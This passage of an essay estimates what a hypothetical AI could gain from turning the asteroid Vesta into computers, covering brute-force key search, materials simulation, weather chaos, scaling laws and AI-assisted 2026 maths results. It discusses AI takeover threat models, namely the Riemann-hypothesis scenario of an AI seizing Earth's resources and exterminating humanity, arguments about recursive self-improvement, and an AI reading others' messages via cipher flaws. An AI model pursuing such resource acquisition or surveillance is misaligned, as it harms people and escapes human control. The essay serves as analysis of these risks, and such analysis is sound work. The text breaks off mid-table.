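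Perfect play has no known shortcut of this kind. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that Go with its basic rule against repetition is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the work needed for perfect play must eventually outgrow every polynomial as the board gets larger. The proof does not depend on P ≠ NP. It does not apply to playing Go merely well, and AI programs already play better than any human does, without using a table.

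Finding secret keys is a cleaner test, because the designers of encryption want brute force to be the only way to do it. AES, a standard encryption method, uses keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives 2¹⁴³ logic-gate operations, or about 10⁴³, as the number needed to find a 128-bit key by search. If each operation erases one bit, swarm Vesta would need a tenth of a second and solid Vesta about two and a half years.

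NIST estimates that breaking a 256-bit key takes 2²⁷² gates, or about 8 × 10⁸¹. Swarm Vesta would need 2 × 10³⁰ years to do this, while the universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A 192-bit key would take it some 60 billion years. In one year, the swarm could break keys of only up to about 156 bits, and anyone who wanted to be safe from it could use a longer key.

Quantum computers help less with searching for an encryption key than people often suppose. Grover's algorithm can search N possibilities in roughly √N steps. By step count alone, that would make a 256-bit key only as strong as a 128-bit one, but the steps must run one after another, so splitting the search among machines increases the total work. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calculates that dividing the search among 65,536 machines cuts each machine's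 work by a factor of only 256, so the total work rises 256-fold.

Valsorda calculated that breaking one 128-bit key in ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers, each with 724 reliable qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. By the same method, a 256-bit key would take about 5 × 10⁵² computers, or roughly ten million for every atom in Vesta. NIST also considered much faster machines, with atom-sized parts and a thousand years to run. Together, they would still have to perform 2 × 10⁵⁰ gates per second to break a 256-bit key, about 4,000 times the maximum rate of the Vesta swarm with reversible computing.

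All these calculations assume that nobody finds a weakness in the cipher. If a system's mathematics has a structure that an attacker can use, breaking it can take far less computing. Another quantum method, Shor's algorithm, could break a widely used 256-bit elliptic-curve system with about 70 million gates. Valsorda calculated that searching for a 128-bit AES key would take 4 × 10²³ times as much computing, a larger ratio than the one between swarm Vesta and today's chips.

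AI systems have begun to find such weaknesses. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems, but said NIST's newer standards, designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the flaws. A superhuman AI that wanted to read other people's messages would probably make better use of its computing by looking for flaws than by trying keys.

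### Simulating materials

Unlike perfect chess, better materials would be useful to almost anyone who builds things. Engineers would like to predict properties such as the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell can absorb. In principle, a physicist can calculate it by solving the Schrödinger equation for all the electrons in the material.

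The electrons repel one another, so nobody can work out where one is likely to be without considering all the others. An exact description needs a value for every combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, so the 28 electrons in a sodium–chlorine pair from a salt crystal have 10⁸⁴ combinations. Because electrons are interchangeable, many of these are duplicates, but about 10⁶² remain. Storing the values for about 18 electrons would fill Vesta's entire storage.

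Physicists approximate the behaviour of electrons in materials rather than calculate it exactly. A common method that needs relatively little computing, the local density approximation, treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform gas. Its computing time grows as the cube of the system's size, and it often underestimates the band gaps of simple crystals by a factor of two or more. The computing time for a better method, called GW, grows as the fourth power. In calculations published in 2006, the most rigorous version of GW was still off by 8 per cent for the band gap of diamond and 11 per cent for that of zinc oxide.

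Suppose the faster method takes a minute for 100 electrons on a computer with 128 processor cores, and GW takes 100 minutes. For 10,000 electrons, the faster method would need about two years and GW about 19,000 years. One square kilometre of swarm Vesta, fitted with chips no more efficient than an H100, could do the GW calculation in under an hour. The figure for diamond would still be 8 per cent off, because the error comes from the approximation.

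More computing can also improve accuracy, but the amount needed rises more steeply. Chemists who need precise results for small molecules often use a method called coupled cluster, which requires computing that grows as about n⁷, where n is the size of the system. With 10²¹ times as much computing, they could apply it to systems 1,000 times as large. Of the examples here, this is probably the best case for a giant ordinary computer, because the answers would be useful and the gain would be large.

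A superhuman AI would very likely also invent better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they could be, and nothing in mathematics guarantees a fast and accurate method for every material. Instead of calculating, the AI could make the crystal and measure it. It might have to do this anyway for a real sample, because the calculation describes a perfect crystal and the sample has unknown impurities.

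Quantum computers could help with this problem far more than with the search for keys. A quantum computer can represent the joint state of many electrons in the joint state of its qubits. On the same coarse grid, 28 electrons would need about 280 qubits, while an ordinary computer would have to store 10⁶² values or more. Each reliable qubit may require hundreds or thousands of imperfect ones, and theorists expect some materials would stay hard to simulate even for a perfect machine. Still, a quantum computer the size of a building might simulate many materials that an asteroid full of ordinary chips could not.

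### Chaos and the missing measurements

Weather forecasters have long known all the relevant equations, but the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting data grow. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on AI weather forecasting, estimates that these errors double roughly once a day. At that rate, each extra day of forecast requires starting data twice as accurate, and ten extra days require data about 1,000 times as accurate.

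More computing lets a weather forecaster divide the air into smaller boxes. Halving each box's dimensions and the length of each time step multiplies the work by 16. With 10²¹ times as much computing, boxes 10 kilometres wide could shrink to less than 6 centimetres. If the starting error shrank in proportion, forecasts could reach about 17 days further ahead. But someone would have to measure the air every 6 centimetres all over the world, and a computer in space cannot calculate those measurements.

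The gain would probably be smaller even with perfect instruments. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors grow faster at smaller scales, so that a mistake about a small gust soon spoils the forecast for a storm. Suppose the first halving of the error adds one day to the forecast's range, the next adds half a day, the next a quarter, and so on. Then the total gain never exceeds two days, however accurate the data become.

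Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the smallest errors in physics-based models of the atmosphere grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models mostly lack this rapid growth because their training data leave out the small, fast motions. When the researchers ran an AI model called Pangu-Weather in steps of one hour rather than 24, which gave more detail and took more computing, errors began to grow much as they do in the physics-based models. The length of a useful forecast fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

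Some researchers doubt that the limit is about two weeks. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting data of GraphCast, another AI model, for dates in 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. The adjusted forecasts had 86 per cent less error at ten days and kept some skill for 33 days. So from some starting states, a model can track the real atmosphere for a month.

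However, Vonich and Hakim found those states by using the weather that followed, which a forecaster cannot know. The same states reduced Pangu-Weather's error by at most 21 per cent, which suggests that many of the adjustments compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Each of the longest adjustments took about four hours on a single chip, so forecasters lacked information about the air far more than computing power.

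Some systems also take a great deal of computation to predict even when their rules and starting state are known perfectly. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run its rules step by step. Such a system can occupy a computer indefinitely. A larger computer could simulate a larger system, but, as with Gildert's chain of dependent steps, it could not simulate the same system much faster.

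Wolfram also gives a reason to want a larger mind. He thinks brains cope with the world by finding "pockets of reducibility", features that can be predicted with a shortcut, and that a bigger brain might consider more of these at once. Kepler's laws, for example, let an astronomer predict where a planet will be next year without calculating its position on every day in between. Nobody knows how many useful shortcuts remain, or whether finding them takes a bigger brain or only a good idea.

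### Tasks that never end

Unlike solving chess, calculating π never ends, because there is always another digit. The work per digit rises only slowly, so swarm Vesta could fill its storage with about 10⁴⁴ digits, perhaps within weeks if signal delays did not slow it down. To find more, it would then have to delete some digits or add another asteroid. About 40 digits are enough to calculate the circumference of the observable universe to within the width of an atom.

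Ideal reasoning is a more interesting endless task, because it looks like something a superhuman AI should want. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a perfect way to predict the next item in any sequence of data. His method takes every computer program that could have produced the data so far and averages their predictions, giving a program of length L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ so that simple explanations count for more. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to an ideal agent called AIXI, which chooses the actions that bring the most reward on average across all such programs.

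No computer can run either of them exactly, because some programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all. Hutter therefore also described a version that considers only programs up to L bits long and runs each for at most t steps. Each decision takes about t × 2ᴸ steps, so raising L by one bit doubles the work.

Today's AI chips could try every program up to about 90 bits long if they ran each for 1,000 steps and had a year to make one decision. Swarm Vesta could reach about 160 bits. Those lengths equal about 11 and 20 characters of ordinary text. Almost any useful scientific theory would be a far longer program, so an AI that found its theories this way would learn very little more by growing to the size of an asteroid. People and present AI systems find long theories by building on shorter ones that already work.

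Some mathematical questions can absorb even more. The "busy beaver" problem is to find how long the simplest possible computers can run before they stop. In 2024, a group of amateur and professional mathematicians proved that the longest run for machines with five internal states is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the number is so large that no physical computer could hold its digits. The answers grow faster than any function a program can calculate, so no single method can find them all. An AI that cared about these numbers for their own sake would always have a use for more hardware, though most of what it added would find nothing.

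### Naam's argument and Gwern's reply

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, used this kind of steep growth to argue that an AI could not improve itself without limit. He wrote that computing per dollar had grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet computational chemistry was still hard. If designing a mind is similar, each improvement would take more computing than the last, and an AI redesigning itself would soon run out of improvements worth making.

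Naam gave an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence. If a human team of intelligence 1 can build an AI of intelligence 2, then a designer of intelligence I can build one of intelligence √(4I). The first AI therefore builds a successor of intelligence 2.83, a gain of about 40 per cent, and that successor builds one of 3.36, a gain of 19 per cent. The series approaches 4, twice the intelligence of the first AI, without reaching it.

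He also pointed to companies such as Intel, which employed tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Progress was impressive, but each doubling still took about the same time. William Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question resembled estimates of the number of alien civilizations, which multiply several probabilities that nobody knows well.

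The example assumes fixed hardware. If the AI has H times as much computing and can use it all for design, the formula becomes √(4IH) and the limit rises from 4 to 4H. Swarm Vesta would then make the AI 10²¹ times as intelligent, though it is unclear what that would mean. If each further unit of intelligence doubles the difficulty, the same hardware raises the limit only from 4 to about 78. So even if rising difficulty stops an AI from improving on a fixed computer, the AI can still have a reason to want a much larger one.

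Nobody has measured how difficult it is to design minds at these levels. According to a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, it is very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, so that intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that predictions of runaway growth rest on assumptions their supporters have not justified. Confident predictions that growth will stop also rest on unjustified assumptions.

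The pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputed a broader version of Naam's argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. That argument assumes that most important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It also assumes that slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, and that these add up to little over time. Gwern thought each premise was doubtful or false.

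Gwern's first objection was that the theorems mostly concern exact answers in the worst case, which people seldom need. By trying every route, swarm Vesta could find the shortest one through at most 43 cities, but researchers using cleverer methods on ordinary computers have found the shortest route through 85,900. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Planning programs have solved problems with nearly 20 million yes-or-no variables in under 15 seconds.

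Complexity classes also ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same exponential growth in difficulty even if one of them runs a million times faster, has better rules of thumb or owns more machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, noted that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would only need better rules of thumb than those evolution gave people, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

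An agent can also change a problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow markings on the floor. Gwern cited a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann that people would predict stable processes and control unstable ones. An AI with swarm Vesta's power supply might find it easier to push a storm off course than to predict it a month ahead. Forecasters have changed their problem too. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take 10³⁰ years of data. Modern AI models use about 40 years because they learn general patterns, so they don't need a record of the same weather happening before.

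Finally, small advantages can have large effects. Gwern compared the best chess program of 2016 with Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings implied that the program would win about 94 per cent of single games but 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Human brains have about 113 times as many neurons as cat brains, and each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet humans, unlike cats, have remade the planet.

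These replies are convincing against the idea that complexity would keep AI near the human level, but they are a much weaker case for planet-sized computers. If good approximations take little computing, an AI can get most of the benefit before it needs to turn an asteroid into a computer. If changing the problem works better than brute force, it may never need to. Small advantages matter most when a close rival is competing for the same prize, and an AI without rivals would gain nothing beyond the advantage itself.

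Proving which route through the 1,904,711 cities of the world tour is the shortest might take swarm Vesta longer than the Sun will shine, if no one found a better method. But the shortest route can be at most 0.0474 per cent shorter than the best one already found, or about 5 metres in every 10 kilometres.

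## Measured returns to computing in games, forecasting and AI models

Complexity theory describes how much work a problem takes, but people have also measured how much extra computing improves results in practice. In several fields, each tenfold increase in computing brought roughly the same gain. The longest of these records covers almost a trillionfold increase. Even with chips no more efficient than an H100, Swarm Vesta would have 25 trillion times the capacity of all the world's AI chips in March 2026, far beyond the range anyone has measured.

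### Five fields since the 1950s

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) examined chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they collected records of how well systems performed and how much computing they used, then fitted a logarithmic curve to estimate the gain from a tenfold increase in computing.

| Field | Data | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
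|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 results since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Weather | US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 systems | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration | BP's exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points more successes, after removing a downward trend | 85% |

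The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 242 higher than the opponent should score about 80 per cent of the points, and one rated 400 higher about 91 per cent.

Chess shows why steady gains take so much computing. If each player has ten possible moves each turn, a program must consider 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and 100 times as many to look six moves ahead. Chess programs improved by about 38 rating points a year while the computing they used grew by 38 per cent a year. If the builders had instead added the same number of processors every year, the yearly gains would have shrunk towards zero.

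But forecasters also gained satellites and programmers found better methods, and anything that rises over the same decades as computing will seem to depend on it. Thompson and colleagues replied that engineers had tested the effect directly, for example by letting a forecast that normally runs for one hour run for two. Such tests show that somewhat more computing helps, but they can't show how much of a 45-year improvement computing would have brought by itself. Thompson and colleagues accept that their figures include the changes in method needed to use the new machines.

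The oil figures suggest a different reason to keep buying computers, which is to slow a decline in results. With a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by about 14 percentage points a year as the easy wells ran out. BP's computing grew by 70 per cent a year, which by the same estimates offset only about 10 of those points. These figures cover only BP, because Thompson and colleagues had too few data points for two of the other three companies they considered and did not trust the data for the third.

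AI has since changed two of the five fields. A physics-based weather forecast calculates the motion of the air step by step on a supercomputer. GraphCast, the AI model whose starting data Vonich and Hakim adjusted, learned from past weather and can produce a ten-day forecast in about a minute on a single chip. In tests published in 2023, it was more accurate than the leading European physics-based model on most measures. GraphCast needs less computing for each forecast, but it relies on earlier supercomputer work that reconstructed the past weather it learned from.

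In protein folding, a new method has already brought scores close to the maximum on a fairly modest computer. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and could work out the computing used for only five systems. Two of these were versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned to predict the shapes of proteins from known examples. By 2021 the best score was about 92 out of 100. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase in computing, a little more than one further tenfold increase would reach the maximum. The most demanding of the five systems used about 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

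### Controlled experiments with board games

Board games allow cleaner experiments, because a researcher can change the amount of computing and keep everything else the same. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Like DeepMind's program AlphaZero, the networks learned by playing against themselves, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million matches.

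The best rating for a given amount of training computing rose by about 500 Elo points with each tenfold increase. A player with twice its opponent's computing won about two-thirds of the time. The gains continued until the programs played perfectly, then stopped. Each step up in board size multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. If that pattern held, 25 trillion times as much computing would extend perfect play from a 9 by 9 board to about 24 by 24.

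Jones noticed that a simple lottery gives the same odds. If each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins, a player with twice its opponent's computing wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps extra computing in Hex mostly gives a player more chances to find a good strategy, though Jones treated the match as a possible coincidence.

Each network improved slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. The straight line came from taking the best network at each level of computing, as larger networks overtook smaller ones that had reached their limit. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a similar pattern in more than 2,000 AI players of Connect Four and Pentago. Ratings rose by about 220 points for each tenfold increase in training computing until the players were close to perfect.

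The strongest chess programs gain less from extra time than weaker ones do. In October 2021, *time odds matches* reported 35,750 games in which chess engines played copies of themselves that had more time to think. Fruit 2.1, rated around 2,700, gained between 112 and 124 rating points from each of four successive doublings of its time. Stockfish 14, rated around 3,700, gained 38, 35, 15 and 24. When one copy of Stockfish had 16 seconds a move and the other had eight, 89 per cent of the games were draws.

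Those draws make it hard to tell whether the engine has stopped improving or is still improving in ways the results no longer show. *Useful data*, from the Stockfish project's wiki, reports tests that help distinguish the two. Stockfish 14 was given extra time against the newer Stockfish 17. In short games from balanced openings, the first two doublings of its time gained Stockfish 14 an average of 49 points each, but the next gained only 26. From lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws, the first two gained an average of 62 points each and the next gained 59.

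Balanced chess games therefore understate some of the benefit of thinking longer. The gain from each doubling still shrank in longer games, though less than the balanced games suggested. When games were six times as long, each doubling added only about 40 points, even from lopsided openings.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured the effect of search on playing strength over a wider range. Braun trained a small chess network for two and a half days on eight graphics chips, then varied how much it searched before each move. Its rating was 2,456 with 100 searches, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The three tenfold increases therefore added 469, 189 and 137 points. Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, so it is unclear whether the last two gains differ, but both were much smaller than the first.

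### Training and thinking time in AI models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and researchers call its average prediction error the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of the computing used in training. With their exponent of about 0.05, ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. Returns on such a curve diminish from the start, but in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* Gwern argues that the term "diminishing returns" should be kept for results worse than the known power laws predict.

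Neumann and Gros note that these laws hold only when neither the size of the model nor the amount of training data limits performance. An AI that converted Vesta into chips would have far more computing power but the same human writing to learn from, unless it generated useful data itself or gathered more from the world. The loss also has a floor, because no amount of computing can predict a word with certainty when the writer could equally well have chosen another.

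Inference computing, the computing a model uses while working on a task, can partly replace training. In Jones's experiments on the largest Hex board, a network given ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth as much searching. Jones was surprised that the exchange was so simple, and suggested this was because searching has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position the network might meet.

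The research organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI agents that do practical work. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take skilled people two hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, from December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord examined a METR chart that plots this horizon against the money spent on computing for each task. The curve for every AI model on the chart eventually flattens, while the line for people is nearly straight because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour job.

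Ord first looked for each model's "sweet spot", the point where its work costs least per hour of human work replaced. Before this point, spending 10 per cent more extends the horizon by more than 10 per cent, and after it by less. At their sweet spots, the models cost from 40 cents an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

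OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks, or roughly $10 a task, but $120 an hour for two-hour tasks, or $240 a task. The longer tasks were 2.7 times the length and cost about 24 times as much. At that rate, each doubling of the length multiplied the cost by nearly ten. Ord counted a model as saturated once 10 per cent more spending extended its horizon by only 1 per cent. Even if returns fell no further, doubling the horizon from that point would take about 1,000 times as much computing.

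Ord also compared models and found moderate evidence that those with longer time horizons cost more per hour. If so, part of the rapid growth in time horizons came from spending more on each task. Ord cautioned that the chart covered only a few models, that the prices for OpenAI's models were probably too high, and that some models gave no answer until the last moment, so they may have been making progress while their curves looked flat.

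The essay *Agent economics* uses an earlier model of Ord's to explain why long tasks might become so expensive. In this model, an agent's chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, called the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would succeed at half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and about one in 1,000 twenty-hour tasks. If it had to start again after every failure, completing a twenty-hour task would take about 5,000 times as much computing as completing a two-hour one. Even 25 trillion times the computing needed for a two-hour task would only be enough for tasks of about 80 hours, or two working weeks.

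This calculation assumes that nobody can find a mistake until the end. If someone could check the work every two hours, the agent would repeat only the part that failed, and the computing needed would grow in proportion to the length of the task. Doubling the agent's half-life would also let it do tasks twice as long at the same success rate. On very long tasks, an AI would probably gain more from becoming more reliable and checking its work than from trying again on a larger computer.

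### How the choice of measure changes the curve

Whether returns look diminishing depends partly on what is measured. Neumann and Gros point out that an Elo rating is itself a logarithm, equal to 400 log₁₀ γ, where γ is a player's strength. A player's expected share of the points is their own strength divided by the total for both players. In Connect Four, each tenfold increase in computing added 220 Elo points, which looks like a logarithmic return, but it also multiplied γ by about 3.5, which looks like steady exponential growth.

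A test score with a maximum of 100 per cent has to flatten, however fast the AI is improving. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right and a single mistake ruins the task. It has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. If its accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent, its score on a test of single steps goes up by less than one point, but the length of task it has an even chance of completing grows tenfold, to about 690 steps.

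Task length has no maximum, since there is always a longer project, but it can overstate gains. A task that takes a person a year is not necessarily worth 2,000 times as much as one that takes an hour. Economic value is a third possible measure. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a commenter took OpenAI to be arguing that the value of better models was growing exponentially along with their cost. If that argument is right, spending more could remain worthwhile even if every test score flattened.

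Some people argue that intelligence grows as the logarithm of computing power. Their evidence is that AI systems usually need a similar multiple of training computing to go from failing a test to passing nearly all of it, whatever the test. Psychologists also use an S-shaped curve to describe how a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with IQ. Matching the AI results to that curve gives a very rough estimate of 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase in computing, counting better methods as extra computing. At that rate, increasing training computing 25 trillion times would add about 670 points.

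The main objection is that people design tests to produce curves of this shape. They choose questions that are hard but not impossible for current systems, and they stop using a test once most systems pass it. The curves might therefore look much the same even if AI were improving twice as fast. The IQ scale also has little meaning above about 145, because too few people score that high to calibrate it. We therefore learn little from a claim that Vesta would produce a mind with an IQ of 800, except that the computer would be very large.

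Even if the logarithm is right, how useful the extra intelligence would be depends on the task. In a contest, the gap between the two sides matters. If a lead of 100 points is enough to win reliably, 670 points would allow a series of six or seven minds, each of which reliably beats the one before. But an AI that only needed an accurate bridge design might gain nothing from the second mind in the series. People can therefore accept the same curve and still disagree about whether the asteroid is worth using.

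### The falling price of a fixed result

Soon after an AI first achieves a result, the same result takes far less computing. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 13-fold a year on average. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents a question.

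Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of this fall in the price of AI. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the research, the price of computing fell about 1.5-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. If hardware prices still fell at that rate, other causes would have to account for a fall of more than eightfold a year. Much of that fall probably came from smaller models, better training and more efficient software. Some may have come from companies accepting lower profits or larger losses, which would make AI cheaper to buy without reducing the computing it uses.

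How fast prices fall depends on how the fall is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from a threefold to a thousandfold fall per year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Developers may also train models to do well on the tests, and few customers switch to the cheapest model every time. But prices are clearly falling. As further evidence, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the leading models.

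Chess went through the same change over a longer period. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a later program could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. They also found that spending on chess hardware peaked around Deep Blue's matches in 1996 and 1997 and then fell. People were less willing to pay for a bigger machine after one had beaten the champion.

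Better methods can therefore provide much of the gain that people might expect from turning a planet into computers. If the price of a fixed result kept falling 13-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of 25 trillion in about 12 years, which matches the capacity of swarm Vesta relative to today's chips. It is very unlikely to fall that far, because every answer takes some minimum amount of computing. Roodman and Bye also found that the decline slows over time, from 75-fold a year when an AI first reaches a score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

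These savings apply to results already achieved and don't show that the next result will need little computing. A better method can also make a large computer more useful. *Useful data* estimates that Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much computing time to match Stockfish 17 in short games, but 16 times as much in longer ones, so the newer program's advantage, measured in computing time, grew when both programs had more time.

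### Extending the curves to Vesta

The weather record shows that these curves are of little use for predicting what a computer the size of an asteroid could do. In 2017 the average error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead was 3.0°F. If each tenfold increase in computing cut the error by 0.33°F, a billion times as much computing would reduce it to about zero, and further increases would make it negative, which is impossible. Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8 per cent of the remaining error. Under that fit, the error would still be about 0.6°F after 20 tenfold increases.

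Both curves fit the historical data almost equally well, so the data cannot show which would hold for a much larger computer. Neither curve accounts for chaos, which would probably stop the improvement earlier unless measurements of the air also became far more precise.

The chess trend fails too, because no amount of computing can win a drawn position unless the opponent makes a mistake. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, swarm Vesta would add about 3,200 points to the best program's rating, and today's programs would score about one point in every 100 million games against it. Today's best programs would probably draw far more often than that, since they already draw most of their games against copies with twice as much time.

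Small differences in slope also lead to very different predictions when extrapolated this far. Suppose an AI can do two-hour tasks and receives 25 trillion times as much computing for each one. If its horizon kept growing at the rate implied by the two GPT-5 prices, it could do tasks that take a person about 12 working years. If it grew at the rate Ord used to define saturation, it could do tasks that take 44 hours, little more than a working week. The METR curves have each of these slopes at some point, then go nearly flat.

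Predictions are more reliable for smaller increases in computing. Jones found that results on small Hex boards accurately predicted results on larger ones, and that including more board sizes improved the predictions. A developer planning to use ten times as much computing can therefore learn a lot from smaller experiments with the same method. The long historical trends stayed straight partly because people kept replacing old methods with new ones, so extending those trends by another 13 or 20 steps assumes that useful new methods will keep appearing.

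The best possible result limits how much more computing can improve chess play or three-day temperature forecasts, however quickly they improve before reaching it. Nobody knows where such a limit would be for designing new machines or proving new theorems.

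## What hard problems have cost AI, and why total computing still grows

In the best-known story about computronium, an AI designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis takes over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Other versions, like the one in LessWrong's entry, have computronium instead of supercomputers, and in the Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* the AI also exterminates humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar scenario in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

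The story assumes that the problem is too hard for existing computers, and that an AI that wanted the answer would take whatever it needed. The first assumption can now be checked, because a mathematician working with an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Whether an AI with that single goal would stop once it had a proof is a separate question about its goals.

### Three results from 2026

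The zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the positions of these zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them, except a known set called the trivial zeros, lie on one vertical line. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 per cent of the nontrivial zeros.

In August, Anthropic described how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked its AI model Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, copies of the model that each took on part of the work. They ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's arguments. Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it combined results from several earlier papers to raise the proven share of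 zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. It then downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had already found this result, and had subagents prove it again from scratch.

Claude produced 31 million output tokens in the two sessions. A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so that is equivalent to about 23 million words.

The next result took far more computing. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI had heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which were chosen in 2000 and carry a million-dollar prize each. In response, it set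 an unreleased model to work on all those still open.

Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the easier solution, and passed useful findings between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

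The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion output tokens, some 4,200 times as many as Claude's August zeta result. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes work would cost $6.5 million and the zeta result about $1,550.

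The Riemann hypothesis itself was proved in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for six weeks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. In a letter excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge describes combining two ideas in a simplified setting and choosing the right full-scale problem to apply them to. From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced" its partner. The proof took about 17 million lines of Lean. The Hindustan Times reported that the organisation that develops Lean had "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Lean's checker has versions in several programming languages, so an error in one would be unlikely to recur in the others.

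| Result | Time | Output tokens | Price at GPT-6 Astra's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of zeta zeros on the line (August) | Two sessions, the second a day and a half | 31 million | About $1,550 |
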